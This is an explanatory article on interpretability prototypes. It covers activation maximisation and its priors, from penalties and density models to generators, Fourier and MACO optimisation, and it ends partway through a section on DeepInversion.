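# Prototypes of learned concepts and the computational cost of explanations found by optimisation

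## Learned concepts, prototypes and explanation by search

A prototype, in the study of neural networks, is an input that represents a concept the network has learned. An image classifier that recognises zebras holds that concept only as numbers, in the weights set by training and the activity a picture produces in the network. People can't recognise a zebra in those numbers, so researchers look for a picture that represents the concept, either by choosing one from a collection of real images or by computing a new one with an optimiser. They use prototypes to check that a model has learned the intended concept rather than an accidental pattern in its training data, and sometimes to learn about the subject itself from a model that predicts it well.

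Computing a new image requires a numerical search, as do some methods for explaining a single prediction. Each search runs the network many times, and every concept or picture needs its own search. The computation required grows with the size of the network and its inputs.

A prototype shows the general concept of a zebra that the zebra classifier has learned, but it does not explain why the classifier labelled a particular image a zebra.

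### Units

Each layer of a deep neural network consists of neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer below (their activations), adds them up using learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The network's input is the image's pixel values, which are 150,528 numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The final layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network with 1,000 classes, including zebras, on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The activation of the zebra neuron is the input image's zebra score. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

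Neurons in the middle layers have no labels. A convolutional network applies each of its small filters at every position of the image. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, which researchers often study as a whole. They can also study a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. A "unit" can be a neuron, a channel or a direction. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) treats all three as functions that take an input and return a single number. When a channel produces a map of values, that number is the map's average or maximum.

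Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that the directions of some features overlap.

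Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by multiplying each latent by its own learned direction and adding the results. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 latents. Tens of thousands are common, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). That is too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a latent and have a language model describe what they share.

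Researchers now interpret latents and other learned directions far more often than neurons, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Whether latents are easier to interpret is unsettled. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the results so far inconclusive, and an autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several latents. Some researchers now defend the interpretability of neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks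 Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the same year, blames much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons on faults of architecture and weak tools. The dispute matters less for computing a prototype, because a neuron and a latent both return one number for each input, and a search can look for inputs that increase either.

### Forward passes, backward passes and gradient ascent

A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer, from the input to the output. One forward pass over a photograph gives the zebra score and the activation of every other unit in the network.

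A backward pass starts from one chosen number, here the zebra score, and works back through the layers using the chain rule. It produces a gradient, a list of derivatives showing how much the score would change if each quantity used to compute it changed slightly. During training those quantities are the weights, and the optimiser adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. The same procedure works for pixels. Simonyan and colleagues explain that visualising a class resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

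Suppose the search begins with random noise and a low zebra score. The backward pass returns a derivative for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of these derivatives to the image:

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule in this form for a neuron or a channel. The new image should have a slightly higher zebra score. The derivatives are accurate only near the image where they were computed, so each step needs a new forward pass and backward pass, and a search of 500 steps needs 500 of each.

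Activation maximisation usually uses gradient ascent to find an input that drives one unit as high as possible. Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best image, because the activation of a unit deep in the network has many peaks as a function of the pixels, and ascent stops at whichever peak it reaches. Different starting images can therefore lead to different prototypes for the same unit. Someone also has to choose the learning rate and when to stop.

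### Interpreting a concept and explaining a decision

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines terms for the two zebra questions. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and sequences of unknown symbols are not interpretable in this sense. An explanation is the collection of features in an interpretable domain that contributed to the decision on a given example.

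An interpretation of the zebra neuron is one or more pictures. If they show black and white stripes but no animal, that is worth knowing before anyone relies on the classifier. An explanation of why the network labelled a particular photograph "zebra" is usually a heatmap over that photograph, which might highlight the striped flank or the dry grass behind it.

Prototypes and heatmaps cannot replace each other. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a prototype is of little use for understanding a case near the decision boundary, such as a half-hidden animal that the network only just labels a zebra. The ideal zebra does not show which pixels decided the label. A heatmap covers only one image, and Bykov and colleagues argue that such methods are poor at uncovering behaviour that nobody has yet thought to look for.

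Montavon and colleagues also show what happens when the search for a prototype is used to explain a particular photograph. Adding a penalty on distance from the photograph keeps a zebra prototype close to it. A weak penalty gives a local prototype, which is useful when a concept takes several forms. As the penalty gets stronger, the prototype moves towards the photograph, until the search returns the photograph itself and provides no new information. It then makes more sense to ask which features of the photograph make it representative of a zebra. The answer is an attribution, which gives a score for each feature and doesn't require a new image.

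Other authors draw the same distinction using different names. Samek and colleagues speak of global interpretation and local analysis. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on how to make such images, contrasts feature visualization with attribution, and notes that attribution has sometimes been called "feature visualization" too. Much of the literature calls both kinds of result "explanations".

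A prototype is only one form of interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from those words. The text is readable, so it meets the definition of an interpretation. It is not a prototype, though, because it is meant as a description of the activation rather than as an input that would produce it.

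### Choosing a prototype or synthesising one

The simplest way to get a zebra prototype is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the zebra neuron's activation for each, and keep the photographs with the highest activations. These are the neuron's maximally activating examples. They look natural because they are real photographs. Researchers can also look further down the ranking to see what produces a moderate response.

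Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from this idea and listed its difficulties. Someone has to decide how many examples to keep and work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may have caused the response, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. If the top ten photographs all show zebras on dry grass, the grass may or may not have raised the score.

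A synthesised prototype can help with that. The optimiser builds the image, so anything in it either raised the activation or came from the starting image or whatever the researcher added to keep the result natural. *Feature Visualization* gives this as the main reason for using optimisation, because it separates the things that cause a response from things that merely accompany the causes. The drawback is that an unrestrained search tends to leave the range of natural images and produce noisy, unrecognisable patterns that activate the unit strongly. Most methods therefore add a prior, a term or model that steers the search towards natural inputs.

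Both routes assume that the input with the strongest response is a good representative of the concept. Erhan and colleagues describe it only as a first-order picture of what a unit does, and their caution is justified. Bykov and colleagues recorded the "Siberian husky" output of a standard ImageNet classifier across a validation set, and the image with the highest activation belonged to a different class, "dogsled". Pictures with several dogs scored extremely high, and there were signs that snow in the background also raised the score. The top image would mislead anyone looking for a typical husky, but it is quite useful as a warning about what the neuron had learned.

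### Explanations that need a search and explanations that do not

An explanation is optimisation-based if it requires a new search, over inputs, masks or subsets of features, for each thing explained. Activation maximisation is the clearest case, because finding a prototype for the horse neuron means searching again from the beginning, even after finding one for the zebra neuron.

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the saliency map to show where in a picture the evidence for a class lies. They ran a photograph forward through the network, ran the class score backward to the pixels, and displayed the size of each pixel's derivative. Activation maximisation uses the same kind of gradient but takes many steps, while a saliency map needs only one backward pass. Some other attribution methods need little more computation. In measurements by Samek and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation,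 which redistributes the output score backward through the layers, took about three times as long as a forward pass.

Explaining a single decision can also require a search. Samek and colleagues describe a method called Meaningful Perturbation, in which an optimiser looks for a small occluding pattern that lowers the score as much as possible. This takes many runs of the network for the zebra photograph, and the next photograph needs its own search. Choosing prototypes from data requires a forward pass for every image in the collection, which may contain millions, but each pass gives the activations of all units, so one sweep through the collection can provide prototypes for every unit.

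### From 2009 to 2017

Before 2009, researchers who wanted to see what a network had learned mostly looked at its first layer. A first-layer unit responds to a weighted sum of pixels, so the input that activates it most (for a given overall brightness, roughly) is proportional to its weights, which can be displayed as a small picture. This does not work for units in higher layers, so Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed searching for the input instead and named the technique activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, also credits them with introducing the problem.

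They tried it on two kinds of network that had learned without labels, using handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12. They ran the search nine times for each unit, starting each time from random pixels and rescaling the pixel values after every step so that their overall magnitude matched the data. To their surprise, most runs for a unit ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, and the patterns were mostly specific to that unit. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single optimum. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple, and thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-level unit for larger images, though they had hopes for convolutional networks.

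Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, to their knowledge for the first time. Because the training images were labelled, each class had its own output neuron, so they did not have to work out which neuron stood for the class of interest, as researchers had to in earlier work on unlabelled training. The resulting images were recognisable but strange, with several aspects of an object's appearance mixed together in one frame. Their paper also contained the saliency map, so both zebra questions could be answered using the same gradient.

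The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues grew out of a session at a 2017 signal-processing conference. By then, researchers had spent several years looking for priors that would make prototype images less strange. The tutorial describes three versions of the search: one with a simple penalty on the image, one with a learned model of what natural data look like, and one that searches over the codes of an image generator. The rest of the tutorial covers explanations of individual decisions.

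## Computing a prototype by activation maximisation

The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues describes three versions of activation maximisation. Each searches for an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high probability, but they differ in the prior that keeps the search close to natural inputs.

### A penalty on large pixel values

The first version looks for the image x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

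log p(c|x) − λ‖x‖²

Here c is the class, such as "zebra", and p(c|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to that class for the image x. ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Classifiers often work on images from which the average training image has been subtracted, so an x of zero corresponds to a nearly uniform grey picture. Moving a pixel away from grey increases the penalty, so it improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability by more. The resulting prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. Montavon and colleagues note that many of them look unnatural.

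Simonyan and colleagues used this penalty in 2013, but they maximised the raw class score instead of the log-probability. The two are related by the softmax function:

log p(c|x) = s(c) − log Σ exp s(j)

where s(c) is the score of the chosen class and the sum runs over all classes j. A search can therefore raise the probability of "zebra" by lowering the scores of the other classes, and Simonyan and colleagues wanted it to concentrate on the zebra score alone. They also tried maximising the probability itself and got less striking pictures.

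*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* suggests another reason for that poor result. The gradient of a probability is the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm. With 1,000 classes, the probability may start at around a thousandth, which makes the first steps tiny. Maximising the log-probability instead removes this multiplier. The survey favours the log-probability over the raw score because an image that maximises one class's raw score can excite a similar class just as much. For example, an image computed for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

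Without a prior, a search can find images that a classifier labels with high confidence but that look nothing like the class. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this mostly with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Within 50 generations, the algorithm produced images that looked like static but that a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, static images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image with at least 99%. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

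People would not have recognised these patterns, but many contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". These features were enough to produce the label, so nothing in the search favoured adding the rest of the object. Retraining the digit classifier to put such images in a separate class did not solve the problem, because new searches still found images that fooled the retrained network.

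### A model of the data in place of the penalty

Researchers then designed more elaborate priors by hand. Some penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, some blurred the image slightly at every step, and others shifted or rotated it at random so that only robust patterns remained. These priors removed much of the noise but did little to improve the overall composition. According to the survey, a prototype for "bell pepper" might contain several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. A search that changes pixels one by one can raise the score more easily by adding another patch of shiny green skin than by assembling a whole pepper.

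The second version of activation maximisation replaces the penalty with a model of the data:

log p(c|x) + log p(x)

Here p(x) is a probability density, which is high for images that resemble the data and low for static. Bayes' rule shows what the new objective finds:

p(x|c) = p(c|x) p(x) / p(c)

Taking logarithms gives:

log p(x|c) = log p(c|x) + log p(x) − log p(c)

The last term depends only on how common the class is, so it does not affect which image maximises the objective. That image is therefore the one with the highest p(x|c), the most likely input of the class. This holds only as far as the classifier's probabilities and the density model are accurate.

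*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) gives the same derivation and describes the two factors as a "product of experts". A value near zero for either factor makes the product small, so an image needs a reasonable value for both. Montavon and colleagues therefore call p(x) the expert.

The earlier methods are special cases. Searching without a prior treats every image as equally likely. Using the penalty λ‖x‖² is equivalent to assuming that each pixel independently follows a normal distribution centred on grey, with variance 1/(2λ). This describes photographs very crudely, because shuffling the pixels of a zebra photograph leaves the penalty unchanged.

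A better density model has to be learned from data. For simple images, Montavon and colleagues suggest a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, whose log-density is:

log p(x) = Σ log(1 + exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)) − ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The quadratic part resembles the earlier penalty. Each term in the sum increases the density the model assigns to images that match a learned pattern wⱼ. Natural photographs require much more complex models.

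Gradient ascent needs only the gradient of log p(x), which can be approximated without computing the density p(x) itself. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes added noise from its input. If R(x) is the cleaned version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, then (R(x) − x)/σ² approximates the gradient. Each step moves the image slightly towards its cleaned version and slightly towards a higher class probability. Nguyen and colleagues found that this worked poorly on pixels, because the autoencoder modelled images badly and the search explored slowly.

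The derivation also needs a probability, but an inner neuron's activation is not one. The survey solves this by applying the softmax function across all the neurons of a layer. Many methods instead maximise the inner neuron's activation directly, so Bayes' rule no longer guarantees that the result is a most likely input.

### A one-dimensional example

The effect of the prior is easiest to see when each input is a single number. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Inputs of the positive class follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and inputs of the negative class follow one with mean −1 and variance 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the positive class as the logistic function of 2x:

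p(+|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

If the classifier has learned this function perfectly, a good prototype should be close to +1, because that is the most likely positive input.

The slope of log p(+|x) is 2/(1 + exp(2x)), which is positive everywhere, so without a prior there is no best x, and the search keeps increasing x until someone stops it. In practice the search slows down, because the slope shrinks as x grows. At x = 5, the classifier's confidence is already 99.995% and the slope is below 0.0001.

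Subtracting a penalty λx² contributes a slope of −2λx, and the optimum lies where this cancels the slope of log p(+|x), which is 1 − tanh(x). If the true log density log p(x) replaces the penalty, it contributes a slope of tanh(x) − x instead. The two slopes then sum to 1 − x, which is zero at x = 1.

| Prior | Best x | Classifier's confidence there |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinity | Approaches 100% |
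| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1.96 | 98% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.06 | 89% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.34 | 66% |
| True density | 1 | 88% |

The penalty with λ = 0.1 comes close to the right answer only by luck, because nothing in the classifier indicates that 0.1 is a better choice than 0.01 or 1. The classifier is also more confident at 1.96 than at the true prototype, so its confidence is a poor guide to how representative an input is.

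Maximising a raw score changes the prototype again. If the positive class scores 2x and the negative class scores 0, the probabilities are the same as before, but the optimum with a penalty is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the prototype is 10, nine standard deviations from its class mean.

### Searching over a generator's codes

The third version uses a generator, a network that turns a short code into an image, and searches over codes instead of over images:

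log p(c|g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

Here z is a code and g(z) is the image the generator produces from it. The search finds the best code z*, and the prototype is g(z*). Many generators are trained on codes drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. For these generators, the penalty keeps the search among the more probable codes.

This approach comes from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). The generator reconstructed ImageNet pictures from the 4,096 activations of one layer in CaffeNet, a standard classifier. Its training favoured images that matched the original in pixels and learned features, and that a second network could not tell from real photographs.

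Each step of the search runs a forward pass from the code through the generator to an image, and then through the classifier to the chosen neuron. A backward pass along the same path gives the gradient for each number in the code. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues maximised the neuron's activation with a small penalty on the code (λ = 0.005). They also kept each number within a range based on the codes of real images, which improved the pictures considerably.

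Changing one number in the code can alter many pixels together, which makes it easier to build a whole object. Codes from convolutional layers, where each number describes a small region, typically produced repeated fragments. The best pictures came from codes in a fully connected layer, where each number depends on the whole image. Many of these prototypes looked almost like photographs, for example of a single, centred table lamp.

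They chose the settings by trying random combinations and keeping those that produced the best-looking pictures, so their own judgement of quality also shaped the results. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was. The same generator produced worse pictures when used to interpret classifiers built differently from CaffeNet, and training a new generator for every classifier would have taken a lot of computation. Later work on larger classifiers also tried Fourier representations, matching the statistics of real photographs, and diffusion models.

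In 2017 Montavon and colleagues compared the three versions on a small network that classified MNIST digits. The first used a penalty on distance from the average image of the digit, the second a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, and the third a generator with a penalty on distance from the digit's average code. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only those made with the Boltzmann machine or the generator looked sharp and realistic. A classifier's certainty therefore cannot be used to tell a good prototype from a poor one. The comparison covered only one small network and simple images, and the researchers judged realism by eye and did not test whether the prototypes helped people.

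### How strong the prior should be

A prior can be too weak or too strong, and Montavon and colleagues describe the range between the extremes:

- **Absent or very weak.** The search maximises the class probability almost alone, and the prototype may be far from any real data.
- **Slightly too weak.** The prior enforces something general, such as natural colours, but leaves the search room to find unusual inputs.
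- **About right.** The density model matches the data, and the prototype is close to the most likely input of the class.
- **Overfitted.** The density model has sharp peaks around particular examples, and the search mostly maximises the prior.

An overfitted prior can produce a prototype that represents the wrong class. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the density model has learned only one training example, at x = −0.5, and represents it as a narrow peak with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prototype for the positive class is then about −0.49, an input that the classifier gives only a 27% chance of being positive.

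The best strength for the prior depends on what the prototype is for. Someone validating a model wants to find its mistakes, including high scores for inputs that make no sense. An overfitted prior could hide those mistakes by making the prototype look like ordinary data, so Montavon and colleagues recommend a slightly weak prior for validation. Someone who already trusts the model may want to learn about the concept, such as what typically distinguishes one kind of biological sample from another. A weak prior is then the greater risk, because it can produce an input unlike any real member of the class.

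This problem is worse with generators, because a realistic picture might reflect the generator's training more than the classifier's. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They cut the altered pictures into quarters and rearranged them for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. With the same generator for all three, the prototypes for the altered classes were cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred to match, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

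This is good evidence that the generator did not force every prototype to look natural, but the alterations were large and obvious, and a subtler oddity might not have appeared in the prototypes. The survey, which shares three authors with that work, still warns that it can be unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior, the network or both.

The survey also describes how a generator helped expose a fault in a captioning network. The survey's authors searched for images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. A prior that allowed only typical photographs of birds on branches would have hidden the mistake.

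### Likely codes and likely images

The generator version replaces the density version's log p(x) with a penalty that favours likely codes. The two are not equivalent, because a likely code does not necessarily produce a likely image.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, give a simple example. Let the code z follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let the generator output s = exp(z). The most likely code, μ, decodes to exp(μ), but the most likely output is exp(μ − σ²). With μ = 0 and σ = 1, these are 1 and about 0.37.

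The difference arises because the generator stretches some parts of the code space more than others. A short interval of codes around 0 keeps roughly its original width, while one around −1 shrinks to about 37% of its width. The codes around −1 are less likely, but their probability is spread over a smaller range of outputs, so the output density is higher there.

For image generators, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, use the corresponding formula:

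p(x) = p(z) · det(JᵀJ)^(−1/2)

J is the matrix of derivatives of the image's pixels with respect to the numbers in the code, and the determinant measures how much the generator stretches the space around z. The formula assumes that no two codes produce the same image. The penalty on codes accounts for p(z) but not for the stretching.

That may be an advantage, because the most likely image is often not a typical one. Krusinga and colleagues trained a generator on MNIST, estimated the density of real digits, and found that the most likely digits were all 1s. The digit 1 is no more common than the others, but images of it are very similar to one another and mostly black, so they lie close together. The 1s were still the most likely when the generator was trained without them. For CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, the most likely images had plain backgrounds and tiny objects.

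When Krusinga and colleagues instead ranked images by the density of their codes, without correcting for stretching, the top digits were varied and the top photographs had large, clear objects. They did not run activation maximisation, so this is only indirect evidence about prototypes. Still, it exposes a weakness in the Bayesian argument, because even with a perfect density model, the most likely picture of an aeroplane might be mostly sky.

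### Concepts that need several prototypes

A single prototype fails to represent a concept that takes several distinct forms. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, and those of one class cluster around −3 and +3 while those of another lie around 0. Gradient ascent on the density of the first class finds only one of its two peaks. Averaging the two peaks would give 0, which belongs to the other class.

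The "grocery store" class in ImageNet includes rows of fruit and vegetables, scenes with a cashier, and shopfronts seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that an ordinary search might develop different forms in different parts of the image, and so mix their colours and objects. They computed a separate prototype for each form:

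1. They ran the roughly 1,300 training images of a class through the network and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
2. They compressed these activations to two dimensions, so that similar images lay near each other, and divided the images into ten clusters.
3. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. They started activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

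The "bell pepper" neuron produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The colours and overall structure were more natural than in earlier prototypes. The network gave some pictures computed for "grocery store" a higher probability for another class, such as "fig" or "custard apple", because one form a grocery store can take in an image is a display of fruit. However, the method needs real images to start from, and someone has to choose the number of clusters.

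Starting the search from different noise often fails to find the different forms. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports that searches with the 2016 generator often converged to the same kind of picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, most results showed a close-up of one plant against a green background, much like the real images with the highest activations. Random training images of cardoons were more varied. Adding a learned prior over the codes made the prototypes more varied.

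An odd-looking prototype may also accurately reflect a varied class. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes an experiment with five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", whose prototypes did not show a whole object in a standard pose. Only 2% of the school bus training images and 3% of the tabby cat images showed one, compared with 49% for "brambling", a bird with a clear prototype. The researchers moved the images showing standard views into five new classes and trained a new network. Its prototypes for the new classes showed an entire bus with wheels and windows and a tabby cat facing forward, so the generator had already been able to draw these views.

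There is no agreed way to tell how many prototypes are enough. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, argue that a good account of a model should cover as much of the variation in its outputs as possible, but note that this coverage is hard to measure for prototypes.

### Prototypes close to a given input

Local prototypes are another way to handle a varied concept, such as a disease with several stages. To compute one, Montavon and colleagues subtract a penalty, η‖x − x₀‖², from the objective, where x₀ is the reference input and η is the penalty's strength.

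The two classes centred on +1 and −1 show what a stronger penalty does to the result. With the true density as the prior, the best x for the positive class becomes:

x = (1 + 2ηx₀) / (1 + 2η)

For the negative class, the 1 at the start of the numerator becomes −1. Suppose x₀ = −2, which clearly belongs to the negative class. With η = 0.5, the prototype is −0.5 for the positive class and −1.5 for the negative class. With η = 5, the prototypes are about −1.73 and −1.91, and the classifier gives the positive-class prototype only a 3% chance of belonging to that class.

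The distance between the two prototypes is 2/(1 + 2η) for any reference input, so it approaches zero as η grows, and in the limit the prototype no longer depends on the class.

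## Prototypes for large image models

Activation maximisation produces worse pictures on large modern classifiers than on the older networks it was developed for. Fine noise often covers the picture, and the same motif may appear many times. Most newer methods are designed to remove one or both faults, and they differ in how much they rely on real images.

### Noise and repeated patterns

Part of the noise comes from how the gradient travels back to the pixels. Many networks contain strided convolutions, which skip positions as they apply a filter, and pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. *Feature Visualization* shows that each such layer puts a checkerboard pattern into the size of the gradient. Every step of gradient ascent adds a little of this pattern to the image, and it builds up over hundreds of steps.

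Networks are also sensitive to fine detail. High frequencies in an image are rapid changes in brightness, as in gravel, and low frequencies are gradual changes, as in a clear sky. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, the gradient often has large high-frequency components because networks use fine textures and other details that mean little to people. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity, using changes too small for people to notice to make the classifier give a wrong label. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that networks trained to resist such changes produce less of this high-frequency noise.

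Prototypes can repeat an object because many convolutional classifiers average each channel over all positions before they compute the class scores. A second ladybird can then raise the "ladybird" score much as the first one did, and nothing in the objective limits the number of ladybirds. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes clusters of ladybirds and butterflies in the prototypes of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Prototypes from a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them, were diffuse and had no clear boundaries.

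### Smoothness penalties and random transformations

The simplest remedy for noise is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

For a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, a checkerboard of zeros and ones has a total variation of 99,904, compared with 224 for an image that is black on the left half and white on the right. The penalty therefore falls mainly on noise, but real edges also add to it, so a strong penalty softens a zebra's stripes. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which averages only pixels with similar values, preserves edges somewhat better.

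Random transformations work on a different principle. Before each forward pass, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the search maximises the average activation over many versions:

maximise E[f(τ(x))]

Here τ is a randomly chosen transformation. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, but a striped flank still looks like a striped flank. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid therefore gains little on average.

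*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 optimisation steps for most of its images, on GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier. At each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

### Optimisation in Fourier space

The same article also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions. Each wave has a complex number, z, that sets its strength and position. The search adjusts these numbers and computes the image from them:

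x = F⁻¹(w · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and w is a fixed weight for each wave, larger for low frequencies. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with random values of z.
2. Compute the image, apply a random transformation, and run the network forward to get the unit's activation.
3. Run the activation backward through the network and the Fourier transform to get a gradient for each number in z.
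4. Take a step along that gradient and repeat.

The weights make broad shapes develop faster than fine detail. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with ten times the weight changes a hundred times as much for the same image gradient, because the weight multiplies the gradient when it passes back to z and multiplies z again when z becomes an image.

Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measured these correlations in the training images and ran the search in a colour space without them.

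This kind of change is called preconditioning. It alters the path of the search but not the best image, since every image remains available with the same activation. The article does not establish whether the better pictures come only from a faster search. The images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that the search had not yet reached an optimum. However, preconditioning also reduced noise with all other priors switched off, so it may affect which local optimum the search reaches.

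The advantage disappears on deeper networks. Fel and colleagues used Fourier optimisation to make ten prototypes for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, and averaged the strength of each frequency across them. The prototypes had much more high-frequency content than real ImageNet photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG, and random transformations did not fix it on modern ones, however many were used. They suspect that extra weight on low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep models, because high frequencies eventually get through.

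### Fixing the magnitudes and searching over phases

Fel and colleagues responded with MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. They write each Fourier number in polar form:

z = r · exp(iφ)

The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests fall. Shifting a picture sideways, with whatever leaves one edge re-entering at the other, changes the phases but not the magnitudes. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

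MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and never changes it. The search adjusts only the phases:

maximise E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))))] over φ

High-frequency noise can't build up, because the total strength of each frequency is constant. There is no penalty to tune, and the search has half as many numbers to adjust. It needs only two random transformations, cropping the image and adding noise. The averages come from real photographs but contain no objects, and researchers can compute them once and reuse them for any network.

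Because of this constraint, every MACO prototype has the same proportion of fine detail, whether the unit responds to clouds or to gravel. The search must also place all its waves somewhere in the image, so parts of the image may have little to do with the unit. To mark those parts, MACO averages the pixel gradients from all the steps into a transparency map, which fades out regions where the gradients were small. The backward pass already computes these gradients, so the map needs no further passes.

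Fixed magnitudes limit noise but still allow the same motif to appear several times. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found highly repetitive patterns in the MACO prototypes of several large networks.

### Matching the activations of real images

Repetition is easier to detect inside the network than in the pixels. If an image contains twelve dog faces, a channel that responds to dog faces is highly active in twelve places, while a real photograph of a dog activates it in one or two. A search can therefore compare a synthesised image's middle-layer activations with those of real images.

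Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, found a source of such information in the network itself. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations of each channel during training and store a running mean and variance for each. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and minimises this quantity:

classification loss + total variation + ‖x‖² + α Σ (‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖)

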